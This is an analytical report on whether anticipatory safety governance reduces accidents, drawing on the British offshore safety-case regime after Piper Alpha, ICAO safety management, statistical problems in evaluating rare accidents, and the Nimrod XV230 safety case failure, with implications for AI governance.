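# Does anticipatory governance reduce AI incidents? Evidence from safety management in high-hazard industries

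## What anticipatory governance means and how its effect could be measured

Anticipatory governance manages dangerous technologies through rules and practices that require people to identify and control hazards before those hazards cause harm in the system governed. Under reactive governance, regulators and companies change their rules and practices in response to harm. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that the anticipatory approach prevents more incidents than the reactive one. AI's record is too short to settle that claim by itself, but offshore oil, chemical plants, aviation, railways and ordinary workplaces have practised forward-looking safety management for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

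The term "anticipatory governance" comes from the study of emerging technologies, where it has a wider meaning. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, David Guston's review of the early history of the American nanotechnology programme, describes "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing new technologies while that is still possible, and includes public engagement as well as foresight. Such a broad capacity is hard to compare with accident counts. The narrower definition, based on what people must do before harm occurs, is easier to test. Under both definitions, governance involves firms as well as governments. Winickoff, writing for the OECD, includes the activities of firms, which do most of the daily work of finding and controlling hazards in hazardous industries.

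An anticipatory measure can fail at three points: nobody foresees the hazard, someone foresees it but nobody acts, or people act but the number of incidents doesn't change. Evidence about one of these points is of little use for judging the others. For example, an inquiry that finds an ignored memo shows that the hazard could be foreseen and that nobody acted on the warning, but not how many accidents other memos prevented.

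### Three sources of action

The most familiar reason to act is that harm has already occurred. For example, after a ferry sinks, investigators work out why and the regulator changes the rules. The sinking is an incident, meaning an event that caused harm or a loss of control. If many people died, it is also a major accident, meaning a rare event with many deaths or very large damage.

People can also act on near misses and precursors. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close. A precursor is a recorded event or condition that tends to come before a serious accident, such as a gas leak before an explosion. Acting on either counts as anticipatory because, although something has already gone wrong, nobody has been harmed yet.

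Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. It is done before the system operates, so it doesn't require an event to have occurred. According to workshop material from ASCOS, a European aviation safety project, analysts start from the proposed operation and ask how it could affect safety, for better or worse, including in ways that nobody intended. For example, if air traffic controllers send text messages to aircraft over a data link, pilots may confuse call signs less often, but a controller may now send an instruction to the wrong aircraft. The weak point is deciding when the search is complete, which EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concedes is difficult.

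The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, uses different terms that only partly match these sources of action. The 2009 edition of its *Safety Management Manual* sorted safety work by the seriousness of the event that starts data collection. Reactive methods start after an accident or serious incident. Proactive methods start from an event with little or no damage, or from an audit or survey. Predictive methods need no triggering event, because airlines continually record data from normal flights and look for signs of trouble. "Predictive" here therefore mostly means monitoring a system that is already running. ICAO treated hazard analysis before operation separately, as part of system design. The 2018 edition named only two main methods, reactive and proactive, and moved flight data analysis under proactive.

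| Source of action | Typical practice | ICAO's term in 2009 | ICAO's term in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Accident investigation | Reactive | Reactive |
| Near misses | Staff reports of low-damage events | Mostly proactive | Proactive |
| Precursors in routine data | Flight data analysis | Predictive | Proactive |
| Hazard analysis in advance | Study of plausible scenarios during design | None; part of system design | None; design factors appear among the things to consider |

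Even within the 2009 manual, ICAO classified methods inconsistently, listing mandatory reporting systems as proactive in one paragraph and as reactive a page or two later. It was clearer about which methods were better, calling predictive methods highly efficient and purely reactive information insufficient. It argued that people can contain a hazard more easily before it has had time to develop. That explains how predictive methods might prevent accidents, but accident counts are needed to test whether they do.

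ICAO's standard on safety management, *Annex 19*, requires companies to combine reactive and proactive methods when they identify hazards. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends this requirement to the data systems of national authorities from 26 November 2026. In practice, organisations lean towards reactive methods. ICAO observes in its material on human performance that they more often collect detailed data only after an accident, an incident or a close call.

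A warehouse with forklift trucks illustrates how anticipatory and reactive sources of safety measures mix. Before it opens, the manager does a hazard analysis, studying the floor plan and separating the footpaths from the truck lanes. In the first month, a worker reports that a truck braked just short of them at a blind corner, and the manager responds to this near miss by putting up a mirror. In the second year, a truck crushes someone's foot, and the manager fits speed limiters to every truck, which is a reactive measure. The company then plans another warehouse and orders trucks with limiters from the start. The limiters are anticipatory in the new building, where no truck has hurt anyone, but they are there because of the injury in the first. Much industrial foresight similarly applies lessons from accidents that happened elsewhere. Researchers will therefore seldom find a purely anticipatory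 programme to compare with a purely reactive one, and in practice they compare programmes with different degrees of anticipation.

### Safety management systems, process safety and safety cases

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's planned and documented way of finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. ICAO's version has four components: a safety policy, risk management, assurance (monitoring whether the controls still work) and promotion (training and communication). The approach spread as governments moved from prescribing equipment to holding companies responsible for their own risks. According to the International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* (2018), it grew in the chemical industry after a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, and offshore after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers.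 It reached transport later. The 50 specialists the forum convened on the subject could not agree on an exact definition, so two studies of "an SMS" may be evaluating rather different things.

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Engineers distinguish it from workplace safety, which deals with falls, cuts and crushed fingers. A refinery can be good at one and poor at the other. Handrails and hard hats do not stop corrosion, so a plant may go years without losing a working day to injury while a pipe gets thinner.

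A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The operator of an offshore platform, for example, must explain how a fire could start, what would detect and contain it, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulator then examines that argument, whereas under a prescriptive rule an inspector checks whether the platform has a specified valve. The safety case often includes a quantified risk assessment, which is a calculation of how often to expect accidents and how many people they would kill. British law has required safety cases offshore since the reforms that followed the Piper Alpha disaster.

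### What would show that incidents fell

Suppose a government orders every chemical plant to carry out hazard analyses, and five years later there are fewer reported explosions. The order may have worked, but some plants may also have closed, managers may have become less willing to report explosions, or the government may have issued the order after an unusually bad year. An evaluator has to rule out these other explanations.

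The basic tool is a comparison group, which is used to estimate what would have happened without the new practice. Ideally, a lottery decides which plants adopt the practice first, so that they differ from the rest only by chance. If that isn't possible, researchers can follow similar plants outside the rule over the same years. Comparisons can mislead when adoption is voluntary. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, cites two studies, in manufacturing and chemicals, in which companies with a certified safety management system had significantly lower accident rates. But a company that seeks a certificate may well have been careful beforehand, so accident rates after certification don't show on their own whether the system made the difference. Researchers also need the earlier records of both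 groups.

Good comparisons are scarce. Thomas screened 2,009 articles and kept 37. Only one was a randomised trial, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Seventeen compared groups over the same period, while sixteen recorded outcomes only after the fact. Many relied on managers to rate both their own safety effort and their own safety record. A manager who thinks well of the company will tend to rate both highly, which produces a correlation even if the effort has no effect. Only 14 of the 37 dealt with systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes. Thomas tells the industry in his summary that these systems do appear to reduce accidents, but his grading of the studies better supports the view in his discussion that even the most recent research cannot adequately answer the question.

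Evaluators also need exposure data, meaning the amount of activity over which incidents are counted, such as flights, hours worked or installations. If airline accidents rise from 20 to 24 a year while the number of flights grows by half, the accident rate per flight falls by a fifth. Without the number of flights, safety would appear to have worsened. AI incident records lack this kind of exposure data.

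Changes in reporting can also move the count in the wrong direction. Imagine that 1,000 near misses happen each year in a rail network and that staff, fearing punishment, report one in ten. The log holds 100 entries. The company then promises not to punish people who report, and it uses what it learns to bring the true number down to 700. Staff now report four in ten, so the log holds 280. Near misses have fallen by 30%, but the recorded number has nearly tripled. The recorded number can also fall without any improvement in safety, as when a manager ties bonuses to a low count and staff stop reporting. ICAO requires states to protect voluntary reporters because people would otherwise stop providing the information. This is good safety practice, but it makes reported counts harder to interpret. Statisticians can avoid the problem by using outcomes that are hard to conceal, such as deaths or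 destroyed aircraft, or instruments that record events whether or not anyone reports them.

Regression to the mean, the least intuitive of these problems, is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one because luck contributed to the extreme. Take 100 identical factories that each average two injuries a year. By chance, about five of them will record five or more injuries in a given year. If the regulator inspects those five, they should average two injuries each the following year, a fall of at least 60%, even if the inspections have no effect. Evaluations of safety reforms are especially prone to this error because governments so often pass reforms after a disaster. Evaluators can correct for it by averaging injuries over several years before the reform and comparing the inspected factories with others that had an equally bad year but were not inspected.

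### How little an accident-free decade proves

Major accidents add a difficulty that no amount of careful bookkeeping removes, which is that there are hardly any of them. Take an industry that expects one major accident in ten years. If accidents happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is

P(no accidents) = e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718 and m is the number of accidents expected in that period. Over ten years m is 1, so the chance of a clean decade is e^(−1), or 37%. A rougher calculation gives the same answer: with a 1 in 120 chance of an accident each month, the chance of 120 quiet months in a row is (119/120)^120, also about 37%.

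If accidents happen once a decade on average, a reform that has no effect still has a better than one-in-three chance of being followed by a decade without one. That chance falls to 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, when the expected number of accidents, m, reaches about 3, so it would take thirty years without an accident to meet the threshold.

| Accident-free years | Chance if nothing changed | Chance if the reform halved the risk |
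|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |

Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the reform had halved the risk or had done nothing should, after ten years without a major accident, raise their confidence that it halved the risk only from 50% to about 62%. Even if the reform did halve the risk, there is still a 39% chance of at least one major accident in its first ten years, which newspapers would presumably report as evidence that the reform had failed.

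The amount of evidence depends on total exposure, which grows with the number of industries observed as well as with time. Three industries of the same size and risk, watched for ten years, supply as much information as one watched for thirty. Aviation has an advantage because it accumulates exposure quickly. ICAO calls a system ultra-safe when it has fewer than one catastrophic breakdown per million production cycles, and by the same 5% standard, it takes about three million cycles without a catastrophe to support that description. Where there are few installations, collecting enough evidence can take decades. After thirty years, the equipment, workforce and rules will all have changed, so the assumption of a steady accident rate will no longer hold.

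### Why evaluators count precursors, and what they assume

Most evaluators respond by counting something more frequent. If an offshore industry has long averaged 100 gas leaks a year, the count will usually vary by about ten in either direction by chance, so a fall to 70 stands out within a single year. Safety managers call the number of leaks a leading indicator because it measures a condition that precedes harm, in this case explosions. Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened.

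The substitution assumes that whatever reduces the precursor also reduces the accident, in roughly the same proportion. This assumption looks poor for everyday injuries. Thomas highlights a 2008 American study by Elliott and colleagues that found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and rare catastrophic events. An earlier European study by Hurst and colleagues found that scores from a standard audit of safety management could not predict either lost-time injuries or releases of hazardous material. Thomas fairly cautions that a real link could go undetected because catastrophes are so rare. Still, a fall in everyday injuries does not show that a refinery has become less likely to explode.

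A gas leak is a better candidate because it is a step on the way to an explosion. But the number of explosions depends on the number of leaks multiplied by the chance that a leak ignites. If a company cuts its leaks from 100 to 70 but lets its electrical equipment deteriorate until each leak is twice as likely to ignite, the expected number of explosions rises by 40% even though the leading indicator improves. The leak count is also misleading, though less so, if engineers fix the many small leaks and leave the few large ones.

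Some accidents may have no recorded precursor. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whose work the International Transport Forum discusses, suggests that failure can grow out of normal work in complex systems that are already very safe. Staff adopt workarounds to get the job done, the workarounds become routine, and the system drifts towards an accident without any specific defence failing. Staff record nothing because, as far as they can tell, nothing has gone wrong.

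## Offshore oil and gas: British safety cases after Piper Alpha

Few industries have practised such demanding anticipatory governance for as long as British offshore oil and gas, and both the regulator and outside researchers have tried to measure its effects.

Britain introduced the requirement for offshore safety cases in response to a disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump after maintenance, and condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaked from a faulty flange. The vapour exploded, and the disaster destroyed the platform and killed 167 people.

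At the time, the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety through detailed technical rules. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) traces these rules to licence clauses that the government had modelled on an onshore regime from the 1930s. A company could comply with the law by following the rules, so it had little reason to study how its own platform might fail. Under British law, employers elsewhere had been expected to assess their own risks since 1974, but in 1980 a government committee recommended that the Department of Energy stay in charge offshore.

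Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the disaster, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The first was to require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case. He also recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. The government made the Safety Case Regulations in 1992, and they took effect in May 1993. Operators of existing installations had six months to submit their safety cases, and after November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

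### What an operator has to show

A safety case deals with major accidents. The 1992 regulations defined these to include fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances that kill or seriously injure people, major structural damage, helicopter collisions and certain diving emergencies. They also included any other work accident that kills or seriously injures at least five people. The operator has to identify the hazards that could cause such accidents, show that its management system can control them, and show that it has reduced the risk to people as far as is reasonably practicable.

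For a gas leak, the operator works out where gas could escape and how often, how likely it is to ignite, how the fire would spread, and whether people could reach a refuge and then the lifeboats. The operator also lists the equipment that must work at each step, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, sets a performance standard for each item, and explains how it will check that the standard is still met.

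The quantified risk assessment turns these judgements into numbers. Individual risk is one worker's chance of dying in an accident in a year. Multiplying it by the number of workers gives the expected number of deaths a year, which the industry calls potential loss of life. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists an individual risk of 2.2 in 1,000 for one steel platform from 1978. The platform had 214 people on board and, the regulator assumed, as many again on leave, which gives 0.94 expected deaths a year. Managers told interviewers that such calculations helped them to rank risks and sometimes revealed new ones, but some doubted the totals.

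The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" is vague. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, gives the leading legal interpretation, which is that a company must take an effective precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, if a £1 million fire wall would prevent 0.2 deaths over twenty years, and the company values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall. Under the gross disproportion test, the company may still have to build it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit isn't obviously grossly disproportionate.

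Since the law sets no ratio, courts may look to good industry practice. A company that falls short of it will struggle to defend itself, but even one that follows it can lose if a safer method was practicable. The regulator at first promoted cost-benefit calculations like the one above, then came to rely more on good practice. Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, welcomes the change because he objects to putting a price on lives. But good practice consists largely of lessons from earlier accidents, so a company can follow it and still overlook a hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

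### How the regulator examines a case

Specialists at the regulator read the safety case and normally discuss their concerns with the operator before sending an issue note about any that remain. The operator must resolve a level 1 issue before the regulator will accept the case, while a level 2 issue may prevent acceptance. The regulator's senior managers then decide whether to accept the case, and they notify the operator and the workforce's representatives. After acceptance, the case becomes the basis for an inspection plan.

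Hopkins considers this scrutiny essential because, without competent specialists, acceptance becomes a formality, and without inspectors who check that the controls work on the platform, the safety case goes unused. He gives the example of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case escaped outside scrutiny and missed the hazard behind a crash in 2006. He also contrasts the British arrangement with American rules for chemical plants, which require operators to analyse hazards but not to get the regulator's approval before starting up.

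Operators submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline. By the end of March 1995 the regulator had completed 92 assessments, against a plan of 118, and had sent out 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, of which all but 43 had been resolved. Some notes led to substantial work. After specialists raised the possibility of catastrophic mooring failure on a floating platform, the operator replaced six mooring lines. The owner of one drilling rig had failed to show that the risks to people were tolerable, and it withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and about £8 million.

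In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements in engineering or management. Half of the rest clarified the operator's argument, and the other half produced extra information. The Health and Safety Executive argues that these figures understate its influence, because operators who expect a thorough examination will fix problems before they submit their safety cases. That is plausible, and one manager said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles", but nobody measured how many problems operators fixed beforehand.

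Even so, the issue notes are fairly good evidence on the first two of the three points where an anticipatory measure can fail. Specialists and operators found hazards that might otherwise have remained, and operators acted on at least some of them. The regulator was less satisfied with the 13 cases it had received for installations still being designed. Some of these cases came too late for its comments to have much influence on the design.

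### The forecast of a 70% fall in deaths

As part of the 1995 evaluation, researchers from the University of Aberdeen interviewed 78 managers and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. Both groups were broadly positive, and 72% of the workers said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident in how companies were managing risks. More than one in five workers mistakenly believed that the regulator wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence can't have rested entirely on knowledge of the system.

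The interviews also show that the law's effect is hard to isolate. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Companies had started making changes before the law required them, in some cases probably because they expected it. The researchers estimated the cost of complying with the regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, excluding companies' other spending in response to the disaster.

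The regulator's staff estimated the effect on deaths from 13 safety cases that gave risk figures for before and after a programme of improvements. Across the 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of the fall. The individual figures imply that expected deaths on the other ten together fell from about 0.9 a year to about 0.4, which is still a large proportional improvement but represents far fewer lives.

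This was a forecast, and nobody had yet observed a fall in deaths. The companies had calculated the figures themselves, in the same safety cases whose effect the regulator wanted to measure. They had a reason to arrive at a low final figure, because they needed the regulator to accept the case. The final figures would also be accurate only if the companies completed the planned work and it performed as intended.

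The regulator's staff acknowledged that the figures were uncertain but argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. Some errors would. If a company assumes twice as many gas leaks as really occur, both figures may be twice too high, which leaves the percentage fall unchanged. But an error about the improvement itself, such as an overestimate of how long a new fire wall will hold, would not cancel out, and neither would the omission of a hazard from the analysis. If an unrecognised hazard would kill two people a year on these installations both before and after the work, expected deaths would fall from 6 to 3.19 a year, which is a 47% reduction rather than the 70% calculated from the safety cases.

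The starting figure of 4 deaths a year also looks suspicious. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so if everyone else had faced the same risk, the industry should have expected 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha roughly every three years. These installations may have been much more dangerous than average, but there may also be a mistake in the arithmetic. The study defines individual risk as the risk to a person who is continuously exposed, but it gets the total of 4 deaths by multiplying that risk by twice the number of people on board, to include those on leave. If the definition is accurate, this counts the risk for each place on board twice. Correcting it would halve the number of lives saved but would not change the percentage fall.

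The regulator also acknowledged that it had not tested whether the 13 installations were representative, and that commercial plans were part of the reason for the work on the three old platforms. Its staff considered the result broadly compatible with an earlier prediction by the regulator's economists that risk could fall by 90%, but both figures were forecasts. The staff said that firmer conclusions would have to wait for the actual safety record.

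### Oil and gas leaks from 1995 to 2011

Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether the reform worked. The British offshore industry had one on the scale of Piper Alpha in roughly its first 25 years. At that rate, the chance of having none in the following 30 years would be 30% even without reform.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp counted hydrocarbon releases instead. These are leaks of oil or gas, the precursor that led to the explosion on Piper Alpha, and the regulator recorded 4,294 of them between 1992 and 2012. The three economists sorted installations into groups by type, region, water depth and age. They then modelled the number of releases in each group in each year from 1995 to 2011. In simplified form, their model is

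ln(expected releases) = ln(number of installations) + a + b × year + terms for type, region, depth and age

The first term on the right adjusts for exposure. The other terms keep a change in the mix of platforms from being mistaken for a change in safety. The economists were mainly interested in b, because e^b is the ratio of one year's release rate to the previous year's. They estimated this ratio at 0.968, a fall of 3.2% a year. A second version of the model, which allows for leak counts that vary more than the simplest statistical assumption implies, gives a fall of 3.6% a year. Both results are statistically significant.

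Acheampong and colleagues also report a 21% reduction over the whole period, which doesn't fit with these results. A steady fall of 3.2% a year over the 16 yearly steps from 1995 to 2011 compounds to about 41% (0.968^16 ≈ 0.59). The 21% appears to come from misreading an average effect of −0.209 as a percentage, when it is a change in the number of releases per group per year.

Whichever total is right, they attribute the decline to the commitment of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime. The data can't establish this, because they start in 1995, after the regulations had come into force, and include no other country for comparison. Norwegian researchers have studied leaks on their country's platforms, and a similar decline there would have suggested that better technology or some other shared change was responsible. But Norway also uses goal-setting regulation, so the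 comparison would have been imperfect.

The timing is awkward as well. The economists also ran a version of the model that estimates each year separately, with these results:

| Year | Release rate relative to 1995 |
|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | Between 0.95 and 1.08 |
| 2005 | 0.90 |
| 2006 | 0.74 |
| 2007 | 0.70 |
| 2008 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.60 |
| 2010 | 0.59 |
| 2011 | 4.71 |

The rate was nearly flat for a decade and then dropped by about 40% in a few years. It should have been falling by the late 1990s if the regulations had worked quickly, and it should have fallen steadily if they had worked by pushing companies to improve continuously. The figure for 2011 is hard to believe, since it implies that leaks had become almost five times as frequent as in 1995. It may reflect a problem with that year's data. The paper doesn't explain the figure and elsewhere describes releases as gradually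 declining over the decade.

Something other than the original regulations probably changed in the mid-2000s. A revised version of the regulations came into force in 2006, and if that caused the drop, it would still count in favour of safety cases. But the regulator also began inspecting how well companies maintained safety-critical equipment in 2004, and the industry set itself targets for reducing leaks. Acheampong and colleagues couldn't include maintenance spending, which companies keep confidential, and they didn't know how the regulator chose its inspections. Stricter maintenance could explain the drop on its own, although inspectors might have found it harder to enforce if operators hadn't already had to identify their critical equipment.

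The trend also loses statistical significance once the model includes the price of oil, which might matter because companies tend to cut costs when the price is low. In the simpler version of the model, the estimated decline shrinks from 3.2% to 0.8% a year. In the second version it grows from 3.6% to 5.1%, but the estimate becomes too uncertain to be significant. The price of oil rose over much of the same period, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of time. The decline may well have been real, but this model can't show what caused it.

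The fall in major releases is somewhat better evidence of improvement. Acheampong and colleagues report that these fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12, while minor releases fluctuated. Major releases matter most for explosions, and staff are less likely to miss or fail to report them. But these are raw counts without the model's adjustments, and the same problem of attribution applies.

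### Safety cases without a regulator

A better test would compare installations that adopt safety cases with similar ones that don't. Ali (2019) tried this in a master's thesis at the University of Hull, *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry*. He studied a drilling company in the Middle East that introduced safety cases on six onshore rigs in late 2015, although local law didn't require them. He compared incidents on these rigs in the two years before and the two years after, and used four rigs without safety cases as a control group. He found no reduction in major accidents or other incidents.

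He also surveyed supervisors on the company's ten rigs with safety cases, and 42 of the 50 replied. Most did not consider the safety case the most effective tool for reducing major accident risk, but most said the industry still needed it.

The thesis is too small to show that safety cases don't work. Even if each rig had a major accident once every 50 years, a terrible record, we would expect only 0.24 major accidents across six rigs in two years. A safety case could halve or double that risk without a detectable change in the data. Other incidents are more common, but Ali's definition includes near misses, and the number recorded depends on how readily staff report them. Also, the control rigs were offshore, where the work and the hazards are different.

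The study also does not test the British system, since no regulator examined these documents. Ali says that in his experience companies often prepare voluntary safety cases to tick a box or to make a rig easier to market. His result is roughly what Hopkins would predict, since Hopkins emphasises outside scrutiny. But if supporters attribute every disappointing result to poor implementation, no result can be evidence against safety cases. Hopkins approvingly cites Fitzgerald and Breen, who make nearly that argument when they say that the legitimate criticisms all concern implementation.

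Hopkins is more open about the lack of direct evidence. He cites a 2006 review, commissioned by the Health and Safety Executive, of similar rules for hazardous sites on land. The reviewers found no direct evidence that the rules were reducing the risk of major accidents, but they also wouldn't expect to see a statistically robust effect on such rare events. Hopkins therefore relies on expert opinion, including that of a former British regulator who reported near-universal support among managers. These people know the installations well, so their judgement is some evidence, but many of them helped to build the system or spent years working within it.

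### Documents of 800 pages

The industry began complaining about paperwork soon after the regulations took effect. In the 1995 interviews, managers widely described the process as too bureaucratic. Drilling companies objected that the regulator had designed it for large production platforms, and one complained about having to write separate safety cases for identical rigs.

Safety cases have since become very long. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, describe cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, with well over 100 sometimes spent on the management system alone. They blame the requirement that a case be self-contained, because each of the regulator's specialists must find enough detail on their own subject, from electrical protection to the sizing of relief valves. Operators also have to cover lavatories, windows, room temperature and other matters that have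 little to do with explosions. Thompson and Taylor, who are safety consultants, fear that most of the workforce never reads the result.

The regulations have grown along with the safety cases, from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, when Britain rewrote them to implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The new version added major environmental damage to the accidents that a safety case must cover. Thompson and Taylor ask whether the expansion has reduced the risk to workers at all.

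They accept that writing a safety case during design reduces the risk of a major accident, and they don't want to abolish safety cases. They propose a shorter document about major hazards and the equipment that controls them, with links to the technical detail. They also suggest a "light" version for the workforce.

The regulator responded to the early complaints by saying that preparing a case, and knowing that specialists would test it, had started useful arguments inside companies about how to manage safety. On this view, writing a case can make a platform safer even if few people read the finished document. This defence is much weaker if outsiders do the writing. In the early years most companies hired contractors for the quantified risk assessment, although by 1995 many were bringing that work in-house. Ali says that consultants often write the whole case for drilling companies, copying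 much of it from existing manuals, and that the crew may contribute only to a workshop on hazards. Because crews work in rotation, some of the people who have to apply the controls may not have attended the workshop.

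## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

British regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002, including types that had been flying for decades. The Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, had entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. Its safety case was complete by March 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

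The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to review the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The accident is a useful test of anticipation because the law required a search for this kind of hazard and people had carried one out.

### Fuel next to a hot duct

A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), this let the crew shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect, and it could reach about 400 degrees. The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew couldn't get into it.

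The danger grew in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, and BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This uncertainty matters less for judging the safety case, because an analyst didn't need to know which leak would come first to see that fuel could reach a duct hot enough to ignite it.

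There had also been warnings. Nimrods leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, the hot-air duct ruptured on another aircraft, XV227. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call". No maintenance policy covered that part of the duct, according to the station commander's remarks on the rupture, which a user posted in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

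In 1998, an airworthiness review team gave a more general warning about the conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the thirteenth chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, quotes meeting notes in which the team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The chapter also criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures, both of which were precursors they could have studied.

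### Who wrote the safety case and who checked it

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

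BAE's engineers listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73, but they didn't assess it properly. They left 40% of all the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. Many of these entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. The team later classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, although its representatives had not read any of BAE's reports. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

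The safety case only partly missed the hazard. Someone had foreseen a fire at the duct well enough to give it a number, but nobody worked out how fuel would get there or what would put the fire out, and nobody made the aircraft safer in response. Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight when he claimed that proper work would have saved the aircraft, but his judgement is fairly safe because the danger was visible in the layout of a single bay.

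### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's explanation is that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, there was nothing important for the analysis to find. The task became paperwork, and an open hazard looked like an unfinished form rather than a fire risk that still needed investigation.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so only about half the record applied to the aircraft in its final form. If the modified fleet had been likely to suffer one fatal fire every 20 years on average, it would still have had a 47% chance, or e^(−15/20), of getting through its first 15 years without one. The early part of the record also came from younger aircraft, before the heavy use of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Haddon-Cave criticised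 military safety cases generally for treating old aircraft as if they were still in the condition their designers intended.

The people responsible also faced other pressures. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for Nimrods. George Baber, who led the project team, told the review that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain the team's failures but does not think they excuse them.

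### A "risk case" instead

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* counts 90 recommendations in the review. The most far-reaching was to create a new airworthiness regime under an independent military authority. Others dealt with old aircraft, staffing, procurement, relations with contractors, and safety culture.

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases. Many of these documents were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. He noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

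Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the services or their regulator write them themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and that they be short and easy to understand. Eight years later, in a speech to the nuclear industry, he still called safety cases "invaluable" (Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

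Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The ministry's standard defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe for a given use. He proposed "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable, the same legal test that applies offshore. This would have made an unresolved hazard one of the main things to report, rather than a weakness in the argument that the writer had a reason to play down.

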